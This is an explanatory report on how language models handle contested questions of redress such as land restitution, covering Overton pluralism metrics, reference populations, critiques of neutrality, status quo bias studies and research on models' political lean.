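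Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard training after the first stage makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett attribute most of that loss to models dropping irrelevant or unhelpful text and giving longer answers that combine what they would have spread over several before this training. Ordinary training may therefore already push models some way towards the Overton form, which is the most direct alternative to a single balanced summary.

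### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions to describe how well an answer reflects the views people hold. Let *O*<sub>H</sub> be the set of views that people in the reference population support. The reference population is the people whose opinions decide which views an answer must include. Let *O*<sub>M</sub> be the set of views the model presents. Then

Coverage = |*O*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *O*<sub>H</sub>| / |*O*<sub>H</sub>|

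Validity = |*O*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *O*<sub>H</sub>| / |*O*<sub>M</sub>|

The bars mean the number of views in a set, and ∩ means the views in both sets. Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the model's output, and validity is the share of views in the model's output that people hold.

Suppose South Africans hold the six positions listed above, and New Zealanders hold five: keep the present settlements, have the Crown buy private land and return it, pay money only, give tribes a share in governing the land, or stop making settlements. Suppose also that a model gives users in both countries the same five views, two of which nobody holds. The positions are simplified to make the arithmetic easy.

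| View the model lists | Held in South Africa | Held in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Return the land and pay the owner nothing | Yes | No |
| Return the land and have the state pay the owner | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the owner in place and pay the family | Yes | Yes |
| Let the owner and the family draw lots | No | No |
| Ask an international court to redraw the farm's boundaries | No | No |
| **Coverage** | 3/6 | 2/5 |
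| **Validity** | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The same text is a worse answer in New Zealand by both measures, so a developer who reports a coverage score also needs to name the reference population.

Both fractions are needed because a model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. Someone must also merge duplicates before counting. If the model split "have the state pay the owner" into payment in cash and payment in bonds, counting both would raise its validity in South Africa from 3/5 to 4/6, although the answer contained no new position.

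The table also depends on an unstated judgement about how many people must hold a view for it to count, and neither formula includes a threshold. At least one New Zealander surely wants private land returned without payment, so the "No" in that row means that too few people agree.

### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with 1,208 participants chosen to represent the United States. Each participant took three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their view and rated, from 1 to 5, how fully answers from eight models represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

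The researchers grouped people by their votes on statements and counted each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates the answer at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions, so the maximum is 1.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. Together, their answers covered only about 69% of the viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the human ratings for three later models on the 15 political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models were not reliably better. All eleven models are now out of date.

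None of the questions concerned land or reparations. The closest was about diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, on which Poole-Dayan and colleagues found four viewpoints in an earlier version of the paper. Six models each covered two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one, and Gemma 3 covered none. The viewpoint Claude covered was held by 1.7% of the participants who answered the question, or one person out of about 60.

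A viewpoint held by one participant can therefore count as much as one held by a majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. In their example, an answer on gun control covers two of six viewpoints. It scores 0.33 without weighting and 0.66 with it, because about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views. Weighting raises the average across all questions from 0.39 to 0.48, since models tend to cover popular views. It reduces the influence of a lone participant, but it also means that leaving out a small Indigenous group's position barely lowers the score.

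Either score can fail to show which views an answer omits. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that studies of this kind do not discuss which topics an answer leaves out. An answer to the sample question with a coverage of 3/6 might have omitted three positions that favour owners or three that favour claimants, and someone worried about slant would want to know which.

Covering more views may not make a model seem more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven of their models with an earlier study in which Americans judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, but the correlation was 0.41, which could easily arise by chance with only seven models. A trade-off is still plausible, because a bland answer can avoid offending either party while representing few people's reasons.

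Users can also unintentionally narrow the range of views a model gives. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues) compared models' answers with discussions among ordinary people and found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. The study is not about redress, but the people with the most at stake in redress are likely to reveal their beliefs. Someone who mentions that the state took their grandmother's farm could get a shorter list of positions than a student who asks the same question in the abstract.

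### Training a model to cover more

Developers can train models directly to cover a range of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did so with small open models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They started with 218,000 social situations, each paired with several perspectives. After removing near-duplicates, they used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

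They then trained a second model to recognise when two sentences express the same perspective. It pairs each perspective in an answer with at most one in the reference list, so that three versions of one idea cannot earn credit three times. The reward for an answer is

*R* = *a* × coverage + *b* × uniqueness + format

Here *a* and *b* are weights. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that differ from one another. The format term rewards a tidy list followed by a summary. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes it more likely to produce those whose reward is above the group's average.

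The researchers scored answers with an entailment model, which estimates how far each reference perspective follows from an answer. The trained 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7. Before training, it averaged 27.2 when explicitly prompted for several perspectives and 16.6 when given only a hint. On one measure, the trained model beat an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters by 37%. Its average fell from 54.6 on situations with five reference perspectives to 42.3 on those with ten, which matters for a subject with as many positions as land reform.

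The method improves coverage but doesn't reward validity. The answer in the table above has three real positions and two invented ones. In South Africa, its coverage is 3/6, and its uniqueness is 5/5 because all five positions differ. Without the invented positions, coverage would still be 3/6 and uniqueness would be 3/3, so including an invention such as drawing lots for the farm doesn't lower the reward.

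Fu and colleagues also call their reference perspectives human, but a machine wrote them and people reviewed them. Reviewers can remove a bad perspective more easily than they can notice a missing one. If the machine left out the option of giving a tribe a share in governing land, the trained model would get no credit for mentioning it.

### Whose views to collect

Better reference views would have to come from people in the countries concerned, and two well-known datasets of human feedback do not supply them. PRISM has 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, but only its British and American samples were matched to the census, and the conversations are in English. It includes politics because participants were asked to raise controversial subjects in some conversations. But Stray and colleagues note that each person wrote their own prompts and that the dataset does not record participants'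 positions on the issues. Nobody can use it to compare how supporters and opponents of land restitution judged the same answer. Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in five languages. Stray and colleagues report that it has no political prompts, so its Indian participants are unlikely to have rated an answer about reservation.

A developer who ran a new survey would still have to decide how large a group must be for the answer to include its view. One possible rule, called justified representation, comes from research on voting, and *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies it to choosing which online comments to highlight. Suppose *k* comments are chosen to represent *n* people. If at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same comment, the selection must include a comment that at least one of them approves of.

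In an answer with five positions, the rule protects cohesive groups that make up at least a fifth of the population. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were about 3.8% of Australia's population in 2021. Even if they all agreed on something, an answer would need 27 positions to guarantee them one, since 1/0.038 is about 26.3. If they were split evenly between two incompatible demands, each half would be 1.9% of the population and the answer would need 53 positions. Māori are about 18% of New Zealand's population, so if they were united, an answer would need only six positions to guarantee them one.

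A group below the threshold may still have its view included, since other Australians may share it, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. The guarantee it does provide is modest, because a group counts as represented if just one member approves of one item.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger requirement, under which a group several times larger than *n*/*k* is entitled to several positions near its own. For example, if 10,000 people are at one point, 1,000 are at another, and there are 11 positions to hand out, the larger group should get ten and the smaller group one. This makes sense for a citizens' jury, where each member has a vote, but it works badly for a list of opinions. A reader needs to see the majority's view only once, and ten slight variations of it would bury the minority's. Most of the 27 positions in the Australian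 answer would be such variations. A list of views should therefore include each distinct position once, provided it has enough support.

Even identifying the distinct positions is difficult. *Check, Please* (2026) describes a case in which k-means, a standard method for grouping data, assigns one position to a large, tightly knit group and two to a scattered group half its size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted k-means to find their viewpoints. Their version sets the number of groups automatically, so it may not make the same error, but it could in principle still count a large movement united behind one demand as one viewpoint and a smaller, divided movement as two.

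#### The nation or the affected communities

Changing the reference population can do more for a small group than lengthening the list. Suppose a developer includes any view with at least 5% support, and that 60% of Indigenous Australians and 2% of other Australians hold a certain view about returning land. National support is

0.038 × 0.60 + 0.962 × 0.02 ≈ 0.042

The view has 4.2% support, so an answer that counts the nation leaves it out. An answer that counts Indigenous Australians would treat it as the majority opinion. (The 60% and 2% are invented.)

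Counting the views of the whole nation is appealing because it treats citizens equally, and everyone pays for redress through taxes. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Freedman instead proposes choosing between possible answers with a "jury" of models, each trained to predict one person's preferences, and argues that the jury should represent the people the decision affects. Under this principle, a view that matters greatly to a few people still counts even if millions of others have never thought about it.

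But people disagree about who is affected. Returning a South African farm affects the claimants, the present owner, the workers who live there and, if the state pays, every taxpayer. If a developer surveyed only claimants, it might miss the case for paying owners. Someone who thinks the owner never had good title may object to giving owners a say at all, while an owner may object to counting distant relatives of the family who lost the land. People may therefore disagree about whom to survey for some of the same reasons they disagree about restitution. Surveying the whole nation doesn't solve this problem when a claim crosses borders. If a developer pooled Jamaica and Britain for a question about reparations, Jamaicans would make up about 4% of the total.

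The most defensible approach is for a model to include a position if it has substantial support in the country as a whole or within any of the main affected groups, and to say who supports it. A reader learns more from "Most of the claimants' organisations want this, though few other voters do" than from either fact alone. A developer would still have to choose the groups, but users could see the choice and dispute it.

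Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four treated the population as a single group, so none measured how well models cover the views held in one country compared with others, or within a subgroup such as Māori or Dalits. Wu and Bodhwani suggest putting the same disputed question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group considers defensible. Land restitution would be a good first subject for this research.

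### Long answers, fringe views and settled facts

An answer that gave 27 positions 30 words each would run to 810 words. Stray and colleagues tested maximum equal approval with answers of about 150 words. They object that OvertonScore always improves when a model adds a perspective, even if readers tire of the longer answer or approve of it less. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which measures how many factions of lawmakers a compromise statement covers, also warns that longer texts could inflate coverage.

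A model can reduce the problem by giving the four or five most distinct positions and offering to explain others. This works only if it chooses them well, since many users will never ask for the rest. Presenting a list of positions also gives partisans a reason to split theirs into several. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if each perspective gets equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

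Showing the range of views requires a rule for which fringe views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and they let developers add restrictions, such as safety rules. A developer could use such a restriction to exclude a call to drive white farmers from the country, however many people supported it. But a threshold for popular support can also exclude good ideas. One based on a survey of South Africa's voters in 1960, almost all of them white, would probably have excluded the return of land to Black families. A survey of the people the state was removing from their homes would have given the opposite result, so what counts as fringe also depends on who is surveyed.

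The most serious danger is false balance, which means presenting a settled matter as if it were open. Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent it by separating reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or are accepted by the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds. But a false belief can still pass their test of support for a reasonable answer if enough people hold it, and many South Africans may hold false beliefs about the Expropriation Act. A model therefore has to settle questions of fact and law first, and list different views only on what ought to happen now. OvertonScore can't measure whether a model does this, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues deliberately chose questions that don't depend on facts.

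Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that a model state how much support or certainty each answer has. But most positions on redress have not been polled recently, and a model that wrote "about a third of South Africans" without a poll would be making up the figure. It could instead name the parties, courts and claimants' groups that have taken each position, which a user can check.

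## The case that neutrality favours existing arrangements

A model can describe every position on land restitution, and name who holds each one, without helping anyone get land back. Critics of neutrality see this as the main fault of balanced, localized and pluralistic answers. Redress disputes are about who holds land, university places and public jobs now. Critics argue that a model that treats defenders and opponents of that distribution alike leaves it in place, as its defenders want. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, made the moral version of this argument when he said that anyone who stays neutral in a situation of injustice has chosen the oppressor's side.

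The argument is that a balanced answer favours the current owner of disputed land if it leaves readers undecided. The law protects the owner until a court or parliament decides otherwise, so the owner keeps the land unless claimants can bring about a decision. South Africa's 2021 vote on writing nil compensation for expropriated land into the constitution shows how heavily the rules can favour the existing position. The amendment had 204 votes for and 145 against, but it failed because it needed 267, two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly.

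Legal scholars raised this objection against courts long before it was applied to chatbots. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the American scholar Cass Sunstein criticised "status quo neutrality", in which judges treat the existing distribution of property as natural, so that leaving it alone seems neutral and changing it seems partisan. He argued that law had produced that distribution. South African farmland is a clear example, because statutes barred Africans from buying most of it for most of the twentieth century.

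The step about undecided readers is the weakest. Someone who has heard only the owners' case may change sides after a fair account of the claimants', so balance can also promote change. Indecision also doesn't always benefit the stronger party. India's quotas in education and public jobs continue without a new decision, so indecision protects them. But the seats reserved in its legislatures lapse in 2030 unless Parliament extends them, so indecision would end that form of redress.

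### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, argue that full neutrality is impossible, both in principle and technically. Neutrality itself promotes values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. A position midway between left and right is still a political position. Declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality either, because an answer's effects are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it. On the technical side, the people who write the training text and rate the answers have opinions. Models also choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still favour one side in a particular conversation.

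None of this implies that a model should take a side. Players still prefer a referee who tries to be impartial, even though none fully succeeds. Fisher and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible, but they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate it and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it leaves to users. The table applies the eight methods to the sample question of whether land should be returned even if present owners are not paid.

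| Method | What the user would get | Qualities the method lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as the 1913 cutoff, but no reply to the question | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Nearly the same answer for claimant and owner | User control |
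| Reflective neutrality | A model that shares the user's own views | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A model whose developer has described its slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice among models that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair to competing viewpoints, but they also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. These claims are compatible because refusal treats the owner's and the claimant's opinions in a land dispute identically, even though the claimant loses more by it. They note that refusal could keep a minority group from learning its rights.

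Avoiding a question can mislead more subtly. In one example, someone asks a model how much of a budget should go to schools, and it replies that the current share is 30%. The reader may take that figure as an endorsement. A model asked about land restitution could give a similar impression by replying only that the constitution protects property.

### Where an answer starts

To reject neutrality as an aim, a critic also has to show that supposedly neutral answers tend to favour the people who now hold land and places. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, offer a way to look for such a lean. They argue that "bias" means deviation from a standard, which people often leave unnamed. A law can supply the standard when a program makes decisions about individuals, but nothing comparable exists for general conversation. They prefer "positionality", a term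 from feminist philosophy for the position from which someone knows and speaks. The training text, later tuning, the system prompt and the conversation itself each add in turn to a model's position. That position can differ both from the one its makers hold and from the one they intended it to have.

The sample question also starts from an assumption, that returning the land needs justifying and the owner's loss is the harm to weigh. Someone could instead ask about the same farm, "Should owners keep land taken under past racial laws, even if the families who lost it are not paid?" With that wording, keeping the land needs justifying and the families' loss is the harm. A model could answer either question with two paragraphs of equal length, and a grader who compared only length and quality would pass both answers without noticing that the first took current ownership as its baseline.

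Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to be able to identify and contest a model's position, whereas companies tend to present their models as having none. They discuss a proposal by Conti and Seele to publish a statement of the biases that remain in a system. A land claimant could learn from it that a model usually starts from existing title, but few users would read it, and it would not establish where the model ought to start. Murray-Rust and colleagues also overstate the lack of standards. Anyone can check an answer about redress against the statutes. Another standard, though a disputed one, is maximum equal approval, which favours the response that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible.

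A more concrete complaint comes from South Africa. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Ninety-six asked for a story about someone with one of twelve names, either getting out of bed or collecting a school-leaving certificate. The other 16 asked about economic development. A character called Nompilo Tshuma lived in a poor area and drew hope from her family's sacrifices, while one called Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, had a bursary and a plan. McKenna and Tshuma conclude that Black characters face hardship while white characters take action, and that the answers on development neglect explanations from the Global South.

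The researchers call their study small and exploratory. Each model wrote one story for each name and opening, the researchers interpreted the stories themselves, and no prompt mentioned redress. The stories are also hard to judge because Black South Africans are on average much poorer than white South Africans. If every character had a bursary, the stories would hide the inequality that redress is supposed to repair. The complaint is more convincing when a story presents poverty as having no cause, since a reader would then see no reason for anyone to owe anything for it.

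UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* describes a similar finding for four older chatbots. When researchers asked them about nine environmental problems, their answers obscured the responsibility of powerful organisations, neglected marginalised communities and favoured incremental solutions.

### The complaint from the other side

Opponents of group preference reject neutrality for the opposite reason. They think a balanced answer makes racial or caste preference seem more respectable than it is. They argue that a model would not present segregation as one of two reasonable policies, so it should not present racial preference that way either.

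In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a US Supreme Court case about preferences in government contracting, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that laws that subjugate a race are morally and constitutionally equivalent to laws that distribute benefits by race to promote equality. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed in dissent, because the first kind of law perpetuates a caste system and the second tries to end it. If a model presents both opinions as reasonable, its answer is already inconsistent with fully accepting Thomas's premise, because people who accept that premise think support for racial preferences, like support for segregation, is outside the range of reasonable views.

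A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. Its definition of neutrality therefore takes a position on one of the disputed policies.

In the American study by Stray and colleagues, people who disliked balanced answers complained of false balance more often than people who disliked other answers. One participant wrote that there were not two sides to school vouchers and that the other perspectives were wrong. Stray and colleagues also cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Because of this effect, complaints from both camps are weak evidence of slant, and they are equally weak evidence of balance because an answer that annoys both camps can still favour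 current owners.

### Letting a model state its conclusion

Both groups of critics could agree that a model should weigh the arguments and state the conclusion it finds best supported. Supporters call this "truth-seeking", a term Elon Musk has used to promote xAI's chatbot Grok. They argue that giving each side equal space misleads the reader when one side has a much better case. Fisher and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that presenting opposing views equally can make weak ones look credible, and that a neutral model may have to include worse information when the quality of information differs between political viewpoints.

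A stated conclusion is also easier to challenge than a slant hidden in word choice, and some users prefer one. A participant in the study by Stray and colleagues liked a Grok answer on gun control because it gave its verdict immediately and without sugar-coating.

The view that neutrality favours existing arrangements is convincing on questions of history and law, where a model can check its conclusions against records. It is much less convincing on the moral question of whether a blameless buyer should lose land, where a model's verdict may only reflect the most common opinion in its training text or among the people who rated its answers. A lawyer with strong opinions influences a limited number of clients, but a popular model would give the same verdict to claimants and owners in every country where people use it.

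A well-supported conclusion on any subject should at least stay the same when the question is reworded. Recent research suggests that models' policy advice often changes with the wording.

### Existing plans and new ones

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested six chatbots for status quo bias, the tendency to favour an arrangement because it already exists. Their article, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), is about climate policy, but equality is among its topics. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) explains the design. The researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. Each scenario contained a trade-off, which they varied in size from 1 to 100 per cent in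 steps of one percentage point. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, so each chatbot received 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800.

In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asked whether wind farms should stop their turbines during bird migration, a pause that would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the chatbot advised keeping it. A separate model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

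On average, the chatbots recommended proceeding with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports these figures. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The study also reports an odds ratio of 7.5, which is easy to misread. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) presents it as models being 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but the chatbots were only about twice as likely to do so (70/34 ≈ 2.1). Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. They were 70/30, or 2.33, for existing plans and 34/66, or 0.515, for new ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5.

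That is still well below 7.5. The likely reason is that the researchers compared similar prompts with each other, for instance prompts with the same size of trade-off, whereas the two averages mix all the prompts together. Mixing lowers an odds ratio even if the framing has the same effect everywhere, as an invented example with two sizes of trade-off shows:

| | "Proceed", new plan | "Proceed", existing plan | Odds ratio |
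|---|---|---|---|
| Small trade-off | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Large trade-off | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| Average | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

Percentages near 0 or 100 move less than those in the middle when the odds change by the same factor. If every scenario had started at 34%, an odds ratio of 7.5 would have raised each one to about 79%. Because the starting points are spread out, the average rises only to 70%.

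Older models behaved similarly. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated a 1988 psychology experiment using 24 simulated people, who chose among four ways of dividing a budget. Every model tended to favour whichever division the prompt described as the status quo.

A simpler bias, towards answering "no", may explain part of the Waterloo result. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with human participants. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did and also leaned towards answering "no". In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answered "no" to the pause and then to its repeal. A model that answered "no" to every proposal would therefore seem to favour whatever already existed.

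People have this bias too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants read about a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those told that it was planned rated it lower than those told that it was already in place. Some caution about change is sensible, because an existing policy has a record and people have arranged their lives around it. Wynes accepts that favouring the status quo may be good elsewhere, as with proven medical advice. A chatbot that relies on such reasons should state them so that the user can judge whether they apply.

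Nobody has run the Waterloo test on redress. If the tendency to favour existing arrangements extends to it, the same model would defend India's existing caste quotas but advise against a comparable new scheme elsewhere. It would support New Zealand's exclusion of most private land from Treaty settlements but oppose introducing the same exclusion in South Africa. It might have defended race-conscious admissions at American universities before the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2023 and opposed their return afterwards, although the moral arguments had not changed. Its advice would follow each country's past decisions, some of which help dispossessed groups. Researchers could easily check this by describing the same quota once as existing and once as proposed.

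The Waterloo result is stronger evidence against models giving verdicts than against models giving balanced answers. The chatbots recommended a course of action, and their recommendations depended on which option was already in place. If models stated conclusions about redress, as critics want, those conclusions might depend on existing arrangements in the same way. The researchers did not measure whether a balanced answer makes readers more attached to existing arrangements.

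### Replies to the charge of formal equality

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argues that formal equality, which means applying the same rule to everyone whatever their circumstances, reproduces the status quo where one group oppresses another. In response, Stray and colleagues accept that equal approval is a kind of formal equality, but they think her objection seldom succeeds against it.

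They point out that equal approval gives small groups more weight than their share of the population. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population and disagrees with everyone else. One response has an approval score of 0.80 among the majority and 0.30 among the minority, while another scores 0.65 with both. The first response averages 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75 and the second averages 0.65. A developer who maximised average approval would choose the first, while one who sought equal approval would choose the second, even though the majority is nine times larger than the minority.

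Giving small groups extra weight works well when the weaker side is also the smaller one. In South Africa it would mostly help the landowners. A 2017 government audit found that white people, about 7% of the population, owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals. Sides also depend on people's opinions, so a minority can be outnumbered on its own side. If Dalits were a third of the people who favoured a quota, that side's score would mainly reflect what its other supporters thought.

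Stray and colleagues also repeat their argument for a source that both sides share. If a model favoured the weaker side, they argue, the stronger side would probably stop using it. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe for the view that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy.

Claimants have a reason to want a source that both sides trust, because they need votes from people who are not claimants. They can still object that keeping the peace is worth more to people who already have land, much as Martin Luther King complained in 1963 that white moderates preferred an absence of tension to justice. They might also abandon the shared source if they came to see it as the owners' source. Even so, the value of a shared source is the best defence of neutrality for a model that the general public uses, and parliaments and courts can still redistribute land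 while a chatbot stays neutral.

Stray and colleagues argue that people often disagree about which side has more power. This is true of many redress disputes. In India, landowning castes such as the Jats and Marathas have campaigned for reserved places, arguing that they too are disadvantaged. In South Africa, white farmers cite their small share of the vote as evidence that they are the weaker side, while claimants cite how much land the farmers own as evidence that they are not. A developer who decided which side was weaker would be taking a position on part of the dispute.

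But a disputed question can still have a well-supported answer. In 1960, the South African families facing removal were the weaker side by any reasonable measure, since they had neither the vote nor secure title. Stray and colleagues call their preference for equality a "symmetry prior", a starting assumption, and such assumptions should give way to evidence. They concede that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be right, but leave the question of when to future work. Their reply therefore justifies starting from equality, but not keeping to it in a case this clear.

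### Answers from those who reject neutrality

Someone who thinks neutrality protects present owners might want a model to answer the sample question like this:

> Yes. The families lost the land because the law denied them equal rights, and the present owner's title depends on that loss. Leaving the land with the present owner would also be a choice, and the families would continue to bear the loss. An owner who bought in good faith has a real grievance, but it is against the seller or the state that guaranteed the title. The state may decide to compensate that owner, but the families should not have to wait until it does.

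An opponent of group-based redress might want the reverse:

> No. Those laws were wrong because they gave and took property according to race. Taking property now from people who did nothing wrong, to make up for what one group did to another, would repeat the mistake. Anyone who can show that the state took a particular property from their family has a claim against the state, which should pay it from public funds. If the state needs the land itself, it should pay the current owner its full value. Poor people deserve help because they are poor, whatever their ancestry.

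A truth-seeking model could reach either conclusion, or one in between, and it should say how confident it is:

> Land should usually go back to a family that can show what it lost, but the state should normally pay an owner who bought in good faith. I'm confident that the original taking was unjust. I'm less sure who should bear the cost, because that depends on how much weight a later honest purchase deserves. I'd be more willing to refuse payment to someone who inherited the land from the people who took it, or who leaves it idle.

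Murray-Rust and colleagues would presumably want each of these answers to be explicit about its starting point, such as the family's loss in the first and the present owner's innocence in the second.

All three answer the question more directly than a balanced summary does. But a model that gave any of them by default would be presenting one contested moral view as its own to both the farmer near Johannesburg and the family claiming the farm, and a company could not choose between the first two without taking a side. The third, which looks like a compromise, is close to what South Africa's restitution programme already does, so a model might favour it because of status quo bias rather than a judgement about justice. A developer could test for this by asking the reverse question, whether owners should keep the land while the families go unpaid, and by describing payment to owners as current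 practice in one prompt and as a new proposal in another. The model should not give a verdict if its answer changes with the description.

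## Do deployed models lean to one side on redress?

Americans who judge chatbots' political answers mostly find them left-leaning, but there is little published evidence on whether that lean extends to redress. Researchers who have asked models about affirmative action or reparations have usually reported the results as part of an average that also covers dozens of other topics.

### Questions about redress in existing tests

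The clearest result for a single topic comes from the American survey by Stray and colleagues, in which Grok's default answers on affirmative action leaned liberal. Anthropic has released its paired requests, but its headline scores do not separate redress from other topics.

The best-known American study, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, used 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, mentions transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, but gives no separate result for affirmative action or reparations.

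In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made six models choose between supporting and opposing each of 51 American policy topics. These included affirmative action in education and employment, reparations for slavery and systemic racism, and the removal of Confederate monuments, which honour the side that fought to keep slavery in the American Civil War. The models then read up to 80,000 words of a political text and answered again. Of the 14 texts, seven were conservative and seven progressive. The table shows how many of the 51 answers changed after five of the texts.

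| Text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmund Burke, *Reflections on the Revolution in France* | 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Russell Kirk, *The Conservative Mind* | 11 | 21 | 17 | 24 |
| *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme | 16 | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| Karl Marx, *Capital*, volume I | 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| John Rawls, *A Theory of Justice* | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

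Geng and colleagues do not report which answers changed or how any model first answered on reparations. They say only that the models began with mostly progressive answers, which left more for the conservative texts to change. The published figures don't show whether Grok 4 switched sides on reparations after reading *Mandate for Leadership* or whether reparations was among the 25 topics on which it kept its answer.

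The texts could change a model's answer on a topic even without discussing it. In a smaller test with ten topics and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. When the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each topic, it still changed between 83% and 90%. A chatbot that has just summarised a conservative book about something else might therefore answer a question on reparations differently. Newer models have replaced all six models, but answers that change this easily are weak evidence of a settled lean.

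Geng and colleagues also checked whether models acted on their answers. On immigration, for example, a model at a simulated border post had to approve or refuse an applicant with missing documents. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13% of its stated answers but 26% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed about 14% of its answers and 10% of its actions. A university that used a model to sort scholarship applications could not rely on the model's stated views on affirmative action to predict how it would treat applicants.

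### Opinion, help and perceived slant

People use "bias" to mean three different things, which the sample question about returning land even if present owners are not paid helps to separate. A model has a stated opinion if it picks "return the land" when a researcher makes it choose. It gives unequal help if it writes a forceful submission to Parliament for a claimants' association but a weak one for a farmers' union. It has a perceived slant if readers judge that its answer favours one side.

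A model can show one of these leanings without the others. For example, a model whose answers favor returning the land may still write an excellent brief for the owner, and a farmer may still find a model biased if it never gives an opinion but writes "dispossessed families" and "current occupiers".

Each kind of bias also needs its own test. Forced-choice questions measure a model's stated opinions, and matched requests, such as Anthropic's pairs, measure whether it helps one side more than the other. Measuring perceived slant requires asking readers, so the result depends on who they are. A South African lawyer would read "the constitution requires redress" as a statement of law, while an American might read it as a political slogan.

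### American audits

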